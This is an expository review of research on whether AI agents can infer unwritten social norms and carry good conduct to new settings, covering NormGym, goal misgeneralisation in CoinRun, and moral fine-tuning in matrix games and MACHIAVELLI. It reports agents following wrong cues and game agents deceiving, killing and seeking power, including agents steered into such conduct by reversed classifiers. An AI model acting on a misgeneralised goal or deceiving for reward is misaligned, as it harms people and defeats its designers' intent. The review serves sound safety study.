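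More recent studies have mostly used language models. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 to 2026 on how norms emerge, how agents cooperate or free-ride, and how governance fails in societies of such models. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rules, blame and punishment, so these societies can't show whether norms develop without prior knowledge. Arbitrary norms remove part of this difficulty, although a model still starts with the concept of a rule. Wynn and colleagues constructed 48 such norms, whose content should be absent from a model's training data, so that a model that follows one must have learned it from the community.

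## Can an agent work out a norm it could not have known?

An agent that meets an arbitrary norm has to work it out from what people do and what they object to. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues formally define this ability, called normative competence.

A community has a classification, which labels each action in each state as permissible or not, and a sanctioning scheme, which describes how members respond to violations. A newcomer knows neither, so it starts with beliefs about both and updates them as it watches and acts. Hadfield and colleagues compare its return with that of an agent that knew both from the start. The newcomer is ε-competent if

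average return of the informed agent − average return of the newcomer ≤ ε

where the averages cover all the communities it might enter. An agent that does well in one community and badly in the rest is therefore not very competent.

Even an ideal newcomer falls short if it can discover a rule only by breaking it. If the penalty for a violation is 20 points, the newcomer's shortfall is at least about 20 points. Hadfield and colleagues suspect that human communities are easier than this because their norms share a structure. An agent could learn that structure in some communities and use that knowledge when it enters others, an approach they call normative meta-learning.

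A competent agent predicts sanctions and avoids them, so it may steal when nobody is looking, whereas a compliant agent keeps to the community's classification even when a violation would go unpunished. *Artificial Persons* (2026) uses "normative competence" differently, to mean the ability to judge and act in light of a wide range of moral norms, and credits leading language models with a good deal of it. A model with plenty of that ability could still fail to find out which door the customers of a particular café must leave by.

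### A café with an unwritten rule

In Li and colleagues' NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as sitting down and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for walking into someone and 20 for violating the café's norm. A red cross that everyone can see marks the violator for one step. Scripts control the other agents. Most follow the norm, but at least one ignores it during the learning period so that the newcomer can observe violations.

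The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | What decides whether a move is permissible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | The square the agent enters | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | The agent's direction, timing or history | An agent may sit only after visiting a marked zone |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are standing | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
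| Allocation | 11 | Who is using a shared resource, or whose turn it is | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one and blue by the right one |

A language model spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses to move or wait, and writes down its best guess at the norm. It then uses its last guess in six tests. Three are in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three are in another layout, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged each test so that the shortest route violates the norm. The model achieves joint success only if it reaches both goals without a violation, so it cannot succeed by ignoring the norm or by staying where it starts.

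For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of deep Q-network from scratch, separately for each norm, for a million steps in the café. One is a plain network that takes in the whole scene as a list of numbers. The other is convolutional and processes the map as a grid, much as an image-recognition program would. The table gives percentages for the café first and the new layouts second. Task success does not count violations and gives half credit for reaching one goal.

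| Newcomer | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 / 51.3 | 95.7 / 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 / 40.7 | 86.3 / 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 / 16.7 | 90.3 / 87.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small language models | 3.3 / 4.0 | 49.7 / 50.0 |
| Deep Q-network, convolutional | 12.7 / 2.0 | 16.0 / 11.3 |
| Deep Q-network, plain | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.7 / 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 / 88.7 | 99.7 / 97.0 |
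| Best human for each norm | 88 / 88 | 100 / 100 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed more than four-fifths of its failures in the café, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. The difference of 46.7 percentage points is a rough counterpart to ε, although it leaves out the violations the model committed while learning.

The human figure is based on the best of about four attempts at each of 25 norms, because Li and colleagues wanted only to check that the tests were solvable. They asked 50 people to try two norms each. If all the norms were equally hard and each person had a 41 per cent chance of mastering one, the best of four attempts would succeed 88 per cent of the time. People tend to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their local communities from an early age, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative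 Cognition* (2020), so one might expect them to do well here. But on this evidence, they may be far better at this than Opus 5 or no better at all.

Each model also learned each norm only once, so luck could explain much of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it is very unlikely to explain the gap between those two models and the networks.

### Why the networks stopped moving

The networks could play the game. When Li and colleagues trained them without penalties, the plain network reached both goals in every café test, and the convolutional one had a task success of 98.3 per cent. With penalties, task success fell to 10.7 per cent for the plain network and 16.0 per cent for the convolutional one. Joint success rose only slightly, from 10 to 12 of the 150 café tests for the plain network and from 13 to 19 for the convolutional one.

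With penalties, both networks waited on about 55 per cent of their steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited on every step. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low task success.

The rewards make waiting sensible for an agent that doesn't know the norm. The newcomer earns 20 points for the two goals and loses 20 for each violation. It also loses 0.1 points per step whether it moves or waits, so it does better to stand still if it expects to break the norm more than once or twice on the way.

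Early in training, the agent will probably commit many more violations than that. Suppose the norm permits movement only on even-numbered turns. A newcomer that picks among its five actions at random tries to move about four times in five, and about half of those moves are violations. It loses around 8 points per step to penalties and seldom reaches a goal worth 10. Following the norm would still be the best policy, since a 30-step task without violations earns 17 points, but the agent has to take many penalties before it learns this. In the lamp game, false alarms could make quitting the best choice. NormGym has no false alarms, but an agent that can't yet tell which moves are legal has a similar reason to quit.

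The training results fit this explanation. The networks' average scores rose from large negative values to about −25 and −21 per game, close to the −20 that an agent would get by waiting for all 200 steps. The results for each norm family also fit. The convolutional network achieved joint success in 44.4 per cent of café tests with access norms and 9.1 per cent with allocation norms, but in none with procedure or coordination norms. An access norm penalises entering a few squares and leaves the rest of the café safe, which a network can learn as a value for each square, whereas many procedure norms penalise movement itself.

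The collision penalty may also have contributed, because Li and colleagues removed both penalties together. Even with so much waiting, nearly two-thirds of the café tests included a collision.

The researchers also tried to get the networks moving by adding 6 points for each step towards the goal and subtracting 6 for each step away. The convolutional network's task success rose from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent, but its joint success fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent, so the extra points did not help it learn which moves were allowed.

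In the new layouts, joint success fell to 2.0 per cent for both networks. This is weak evidence about whether they had learned a norm, because networks trained without penalties also got lost there, with task success of only 23.7 and 34.3 per cent. The networks had practised in only one café. The language models' performance fell much less, partly because they could already find their way around and partly because a guess expressed in words, such as "leave by the left door", still makes sense in a library.

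### What the language models missed

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the accuracy of every written guess from 1 to 7. People who checked 300 of these ratings agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were correct, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after the model saw others comply.

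In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in NormGym draws a red cross, so a single unsanctioned move should have been enough to refute the guess. The model revised the guess only after its own move drew a sanction at step 96.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the memory the researchers gave the models. In the published prompts, the memory contains a record of each of the last ten steps and of up to five earlier steps on which the newcomer was at fault. Each record includes whether the newcomer had a red cross, but not whether anyone else did. Another agent's cross appears only in the picture for the current step, so the model can use it later only if it mentioned the cross in its reasoning at the time. The memory can't fully explain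 the mistake about the 173 moves, because the picture at each step showed that the agents making them had no crosses.

Compliance is also harder to interpret than a sanction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers did something similar, but they knew what the other agents wanted. The prompts in NormGym don't include the other agents' goals, so an agent that waits may be obeying a norm or letting someone pass. The human participants used the same interface and reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own violations, but they could remember more than ten steps.

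A care robot that learned mainly from its own violations would have to offend residents to find out what they object to, even if it had already seen them scold someone else.

### Telling a norm from a habit

An agent that does watch others has to separate what the community enforces from what its members happen to do. Opus 5 often ended its 200 steps with four or more rules instead of one. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43 per cent of these rules as having no basis in the norm or the instructions, and another 29 per cent as repeating the instructions. Under one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas. Such extra rules do little harm unless they block the way to a goal, which may be why Opus 5 could hold so many and still have the highest joint success.

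Wynn and colleagues, some of whom also worked on NormGym, studied this problem in debates among three models. The newcomer, a small language model (Gemma-3 4B), answers exam questions and can improve its answers by reading the other two models' reasoning. If its message violates a hidden norm, the others reply only "No response." The norm might require a star emoji, or the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates seldom followed the norm, and a version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to.

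The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's message to fit the norm. The most reliable of their four designs uses a language model to make the message consistent with transcripts of the others' messages, without ever stating a rule. It followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. The design that first writes down a rule and then applies it succeeded 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

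Imitation works as long as the norm is the only distinctive thing about the others' messages. When Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied these too, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. One component inferred that every message needed two symbols and two particular words, although the norm required only one of the symbols. Designs that took sanctions into account copied less but still copied some habits.

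In another test, the researchers limited replies to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They cite research in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage. The models did not seem to reduce their copying in this way. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. This is only indirect evidence of copying, because the word limit itself may have made some norms harder to follow.

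In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol was less easily misled. Li and colleagues tested it only on eight norms that it had already mastered, and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as always using the same exit. The model kept a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. In one of the other two, it interpreted the agents' habitual pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way. It is also easier to tell what prompted disapproval in NormGym, because a red cross follows a single move, whereas a refusal in the debate could be a reaction to anything in a message.

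### Can a model practise finding norms?

If models overlook other agents' behaviour, further training might teach them to use it. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it in the café on the remaining 17. Each family of norms had its own version of the model, so the test norms were similar to the training norms. For example, they trained the version for access norms on bans on the left and bottom doors, then tested it on a ban on the right door.

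| Training task | Joint success (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose a permissible action | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge whether another agent's move is a violation | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The best result was 7 successes in 51 tests. The models had learned the skills they practised. For example, their accuracy at judging other agents' moves under the new norms rose from 53 to 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But they made little use of this skill when they had to discover a norm, and they still barely revised their guesses after seeing what happened to others.

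The comparison between training tasks isn't quite fair. The version trained only to judge moves started from the original model, while the other three were first trained on successful games played by language models. Its score of zero may therefore reflect a lack of training in how to play. Li and colleagues also don't report how well a model does after training on the successful games alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 13.7 per cent came from the later training. A larger model might gain more.

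### What the comparison shows about prior knowledge

Opus 5 did much better after 200 steps in the café than the networks did after a million. It can't have learned the norms in advance, because Li and colleagues made them up, but it could have learned what kinds of norm are likely, since people do queue, reserve seats and restrict doors. A model trained on text about such customs may consider "leave by the left door" before odder rules that fit the same sanctions, and so have fewer possibilities to eliminate.

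The language models were also told in their prompts that a social norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, and that they should try to infer the norm. A network, by contrast, receives the crosses as a few unexplained numbers among more than 550. The debate experiment suggests that such guidance matters, since models with only a memory did badly and models with a component built to follow norms did better. But that component also gave the newcomer a second chance to edit its message, often with help from a stronger model.

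The small language models received the same instructions as Opus 5, and their training data must also have included a good deal about rules and blame. They still did worse than the networks in the café, largely because they struggled with the task. Two had task success below 12 per cent. Knowing about norms is of little use to an agent that can't reliably reach a door, so some of Opus 5's advantage must come from its greater general ability.

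Deep Q-networks are only one way of learning from scratch, and a fairly simple one. They trained for a million steps, whereas Köster and colleagues' agents needed about a billion to learn their taboos. The NormGym results show that this method learns almost nothing about most of the norms with these penalties and this much training, but they don't rule out that another agent without prior knowledge could succeed.

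*I Know I Should* says it is also unclear whether human competence with norms comes from general learning or from dedicated mechanisms. For language models, a useful control would leave the red crosses unexplained and not mention norms. If Opus 5 still did well, either its general ability or its own knowledge of norms would be enough without help from the instructions. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, and nobody seems to have published NormGym results for newer models yet.

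NormGym also makes the newcomer's problem easier than it would be in a real café. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the norm never changes, the scripted agents behave predictably, and every violation draws an immediate sanction that everyone can see. If sanctions were delayed or mistaken, a single unpunished move would no longer refute a guess about the norm, and a newcomer would have to weigh many observations. The models made poor use of other agents' behaviour even when one observation was enough.

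## Does norm-following carry over to new environments?

As long as the vegetable bed stays in the middle of the bottom row, a courier that avoids that square earns as much reward as one that avoids vegetables. But on the first board where the bed has moved up a row, the first courier still detours around the same square, which is now bare ground, and tramples the vegetables on the way.

This courier has learned to follow a cue, something that accompanied the rewarded behaviour in training but was not the reason for the reward. It still reaches the door without a wrong turn, so an observer who doesn't consider the vegetables will see no mistake.

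### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it trained on. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. When networks got lost in NormGym's unfamiliar layouts, it was mostly a capability failure.

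Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The game keeps generating new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

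The coin still had some influence on the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it slightly less often than that. The agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them everywhere. A maze game needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the maze's upper right corner, and in tests it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They then let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner, but the agent kept using location as its cue until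 the region was quite large. A designer can't assume that the variety that worked in one game will be enough in another.

A cue can also be a step on the way to the goal. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key, so picking up every key was a good habit. The tests had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

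Looking inside an agent may not reveal which cue it follows. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, but the critic learned to value a particular place. A designer who examined only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

In a new environment, an agent that stays capable but follows the wrong cue for a norm is usually worse than one that loses its capability. An agent that gets lost in an unfamiliar garden may be a nuisance, but one that finds its way easily can break the norm on every trip if it follows the wrong cue.

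### How rare can the unusual boards be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training allows this failure. They divide levels into those where pursuing the proxy goal (the cue) is always as good as pursuing the true goal, and those where it can earn the agent less reward. Only the second kind can teach the agent the difference between the two goals.

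The courier example shows how little those levels may affect the average return. Suppose the vegetable bed is in the bottom row on 98 per cent of the training boards and in the upper row on the other 2 per cent, and the penalty for trampling it is 2. On the usual boards, a courier that avoids vegetables and one that avoids the middle of the bottom row both take the upper row and return 5.90. On the unusual boards, the first walks straight along the bottom row and returns 7.29, while the second takes the upper row, steps on the vegetables at its third step, and returns 5.90 − 2 × 0.9², or 4.28.

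That is a shortfall of about 3 points, but it occurs on only one board in fifty, so the average loss over all boards is 0.06 points out of 5.93, or 1 per cent. A designer who stops training when the agent is within 1 or 2 per cent of the best possible return may therefore end up with either courier.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general version, assuming returns between 0 and 1. If the levels where pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return make up no larger a share of training than the shortfall the designer will tolerate, then some policy that counts as good enough in training pursues the proxy goal everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, so it is compatible with the CoinRun result, where having 2 per cent unusual levels in training made a large difference.

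Their remedy is to replace the fixed mixture of levels with a second program that looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of those. Regret is the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best return possible there. On the courier's boards, the program would choose the unusual board every time, and the shortfall the agent had to remove would grow from 0.06 to 3.

In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret small will earn close to the best possible reward on any mixture of the same levels. In grid-world experiments, existing methods for minimising worst-case regret resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it.

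The remedy works only if the designer can produce the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly on them, and both are harder for norms than for reaching the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these rare cases. If a classifier supplies the penalty, a program that searches for levels where the agent scores badly will probably also find levels where the agent behaved well but the classifier wrongly penalized it.

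### Which cue does the agent pick up?

When several cues fit the training equally well, the one an agent follows depends on its network or that network's history. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

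Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their agents learned to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then chose between pairs of objects they had not trained on together. A cross influenced their choices more than any other shape. The two studies used different objects and images, so both may be right, but together they don't provide a general rule for predicting which cue an agent will prefer.

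Brown and Young's agents at least chose consistently. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one object over the other. A difference of 1, for example, means a 73 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze in this part of the study contained only one object.

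The order of training could also change an agent's final preferences considerably. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 96 trained first on one object and then on another. They kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even when those features no longer earned any reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

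Brown and Young studied only things to pursue, and their mazes contained no norms. If the same effects hold for prohibitions, a courier that has learned to stay off green vegetable beds might learn very little about green flower beds, because avoiding green already keeps it from being penalized. An agent that learns to win before it learns to follow norms, as many agents in earlier sections did, could return to its earlier habits in a game with unfamiliar penalties.

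### From one dilemma to four other games

The courier and the coin collector faced new layouts of a familiar game, whereas *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested whether conduct learned in one game carries over to others. The agent was Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

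The researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate copies of the model with different rewards:

- The selfish reward is the agent's own payoff.
- The deontological reward is a penalty whenever the agent defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- A mixed reward adds the deontological penalty to the agent's own payoff.

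They then tested the agents on four other games. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperation. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. In the last game, defective coordination, the players do best if both defect.

The deontological norm against defecting on a cooperator carried over to these games. The utilitarian agent kept cooperating in all of them, even where cooperation no longer produced the highest total payoff. The totals from simple payoffs, chosen for illustration, show why.

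| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Utilitarian choice if the other cooperates | Utilitarian choice if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | Cooperate | Defect |
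| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | Cooperate | Defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gives the larger combined payoff. The rules "cooperate" and "choose whatever gives the larger combined payoff" therefore earn the same reward in every round, so training could not distinguish between them. The agent learned the simpler rule, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

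The deontological norm was easier to follow in new games because it depends only on the players' moves, so the same conduct satisfies it whatever the payoffs. Even an agent that always cooperated would satisfy it. The agent could therefore follow the norm in a new game without understanding anything about that game. The result still has value, since many real prohibitions also apply regardless of what is at stake.

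Following a norm may also do harm. Suppose two agents with the deontological norm both cooperate in the first round of defective coordination. Neither may then defect, because the other has just cooperated, so they earn a total of 2 every round when they could have earned 8.

Other tests in the same study suggest that the agents' behaviour depended partly on the form of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action labels, or changed the order of the payoffs in the description, the agents no longer reliably behaved as they had learned to. Reordering the payoffs would be unlikely to confuse a person who understood the norm.

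The researchers also report that moral fine-tuning could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. There is reason to test such an agent in other games before concluding that it is no longer selfish, since Brown and Young found that a goal from the first stage of training can persist where the second stage doesn't correct it.

In *MoralReason* (2025), a paper on training language models to apply moral theories, An and Du argue that Tennant and colleagues' evidence for transfer is weak because training was long and the test games were so similar to the training game. The objection is fair for the other matrix games, since all five have two players, two actions and a short list of payoffs. An and Du tested their own method on moral scenarios that were absent from training, and a normalised measure of agreement with the intended theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology.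 Their scenarios are more varied, but the model only answers questions about them and loses nothing by giving the deontological answer, so the test leaves out the temptation that makes norms hard to follow.

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a language model in environments further removed from its training games. The model trained only on numerical games with several players, with explicit moral rewards and no moral language in the text. It then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments whose subject matter was unrelated to those games. That figure is the best result, not an average, but it is the most striking evidence so far that a policy can carry some good conduct into a very different game. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay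 into a common pot that benefits everyone, which shows how much depends on the choice of training game.

Tennant has since given a talk on a framework for "hybrid morality", which combines formal rules with reinforcement learning so that agents both obey rules and internalise moral goals. The talk's abstract includes no results.

### Story games and the price of good conduct

Matrix games reduce a moral choice to two labels. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios in all. The player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Each action has labels for three kinds of bad conduct:

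- ethical violations, such as deception, theft, killing and spying
- disutility, which means reducing other characters' well-being
- power-seeking, which covers gains in money, physical energy, social influence and influence over others' well-being

The benchmark is designed to measure the trade-off between reward and conduct. Mujtaba and colleagues, whose method of blending an agent's probabilities with those of classifiers was described earlier, tested several kinds of agent on ten of its games. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other figures are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100, and lower is better.

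| Agent | Points (%) | All violations | Killing | Deception | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on the score alone | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 | 164 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 106 |
| Steered after training, even blend | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 | 96 |
| Steered after training, classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 | 88 |
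| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 | 101 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 | 99 |
| Perfect judge | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 | 89 |

The agent trained on the score alone earned about two and a half times as many points as random play and committed 62 per cent more violations. In Infocom's adventures, training on the score had increased harm only slightly, because the agents made little progress. Here the agents got far enough to reach situations where violations earned points.

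The trade-off looks much less severe for the agent with an artificial conscience, which Pan and colleagues built by using a classifier for policy shaping during training. Its score fell by 2 percentage points, and its extra violations fell by about nine-tenths. An even blend after training reduced violations slightly further but lowered the score by 14 percentage points.

Timing probably explains much of this difference. An agent trained with the classifier in place can look for other ways to score, whereas one given the classifier only after training still has plans that depend on the actions it now avoids, like the lamp thief who keeps entering the neighbour's house. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones on ethical behaviour. Their steered agent did commit fewer violations, but it earned little more than half as many points as the one trained with a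 conscience.

Steering an already trained agent avoids retraining and lets a designer choose which kind of conduct to discourage. The figures for killing and deception each come from agents steered away from that particular conduct. An even blend of the agent and the classifier cut killing by 38 per cent and deception by 44 per cent, compared with the agent trained on the score. With the classifier in full control, killing fell to half its level under random play while the score stayed about the same as for random play, so poor play alone can't explain the reduction.

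Total violations fell much less, to only 5 per cent below random play. Steering an agent away from one kind of violation can lead it to commit another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, but that deception and spying often moved the opposite way. They suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him.

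Only the classifiers were applied to games they had not been trained on. They learned from the benchmark's training games and averaged about 89 per cent accuracy on the test games. The comic-strip classifier had managed about 74 per cent on unfamiliar plots, but the change from training to test was smaller here because MACHIAVELLI's training and test games share a format and a labelling scheme. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent for 50,000 steps on each of the ten test games, so the experiment does not show how any of these agents would behave in a game it had not played.

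They also reversed the classifiers to test whether steering could undo earlier moral training. Agents trained with an artificial conscience began to deceive, kill and intend harm almost as often as agents trained without one. The rise in unfairness, trespassing and theft was relatively small. Being able to attach a classifier to any agent is convenient for designers, but it also means that good conduct learned in training offers little protection against someone who attaches a different one.

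The language-model results in the table are weak evidence about current models, because Mujtaba and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a 2023 model that scored barely more than random play in these games.

### A claim that moral behaviour does not carry over

Knoks and Slavkovik write that a trained agent's moral behaviour "cannot be reproduced in new environments". The claim is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent learns to act in ways that human judges approve of. They offer no experiment to support it. They present it as one of the challenges facing an approach that Conitzer and colleagues expect to dominate, and say that Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge such challenges.

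The claim is too strong if taken literally. Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback, which would be useless if it affected only the answers that people had judged. The deontological agent that kept its norm in other matrix games is a counterexample if the claim is about reinforcement learning in general. But that agent learned from an explicit penalty, not from people's judgements, so it doesn't settle the narrower claim about learning from such judgements.

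There is much better support for the weaker claim that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The CoinRun agent had a nearly perfect record until the coin was moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem shows why a high average return can hide such a fault, and Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent has the same fault in a moral setting. But Brown and Young's results suggest that behaviour in new environments is not arbitrary, since it depended on the agents' training history in ways the researchers could partly predict.

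Another part of Knoks and Slavkovik's paper explains better why transfer matters, using the example of a person who can buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. Giving because people are dying is a fitting response to the situation, but giving because most doctors have brown eyes is not, even though the donation is the same. Nobody could tell these two donors apart by watching them donate to brown-eyed doctors, or tell the two couriers apart while the vegetable bed stayed in its usual place. An experimenter has to change the eye colour, or move the bed, to find out which feature the agent responds to.

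### Results by degree of transfer

The table sorts the main experiments by how much the test differed from the agent's training and by what was carried over: the agent's own policy, a separate judge, or a rule in words or logic. The percentages come from different tests, so only those within NormGym can be compared with each other. In NormGym, a pass means reaching both goals without breaking the norm. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the combination. An existing judge or written rule would help little with a new norm anyway, unless the new norm resembles an old one.

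In the row for new games, the judges and rules that carried over needed a good deal of human work. The researchers who reused a judge trained new agents for each game. Tomic and colleagues had to supply a new grounding for the factory yard, and they also kept the trained network, so their result belongs partly in the policy column. The policies in the same row had no such help and kept only some of what they had learned.

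| Degree of transfer | Policy | Separate judge | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting positions | NormGym's convolutional network passes 12.7% of tests | – | Claude Opus 5, with a rule it wrote itself, passes 55.3% |
| New layout | Langosco and colleagues: the agent usually runs past a coin that has moved, unless its place varied in training. NormGym's convolutional network passes 2.0% | – | Claude Opus 5 passes 51.3% |
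| New game | Tennant and colleagues: the norm against defecting on a cooperator holds in similar games, but the utilitarian agent cooperates even where it shouldn't. *Pedagogical Games*: up to 35% fewer harmful actions | Al Nahian and colleagues: the comic-strip classifier makes a superhero less violent. Mujtaba and colleagues: an even blend cuts killing by 38% and the score by 47% | Tomic and colleagues: norms for a shop also work in a factory yard, though without any temptation to break them |
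| New norm | Li and colleagues: a small language model passes 13.7% of tests after practice on similar norms | – | – |
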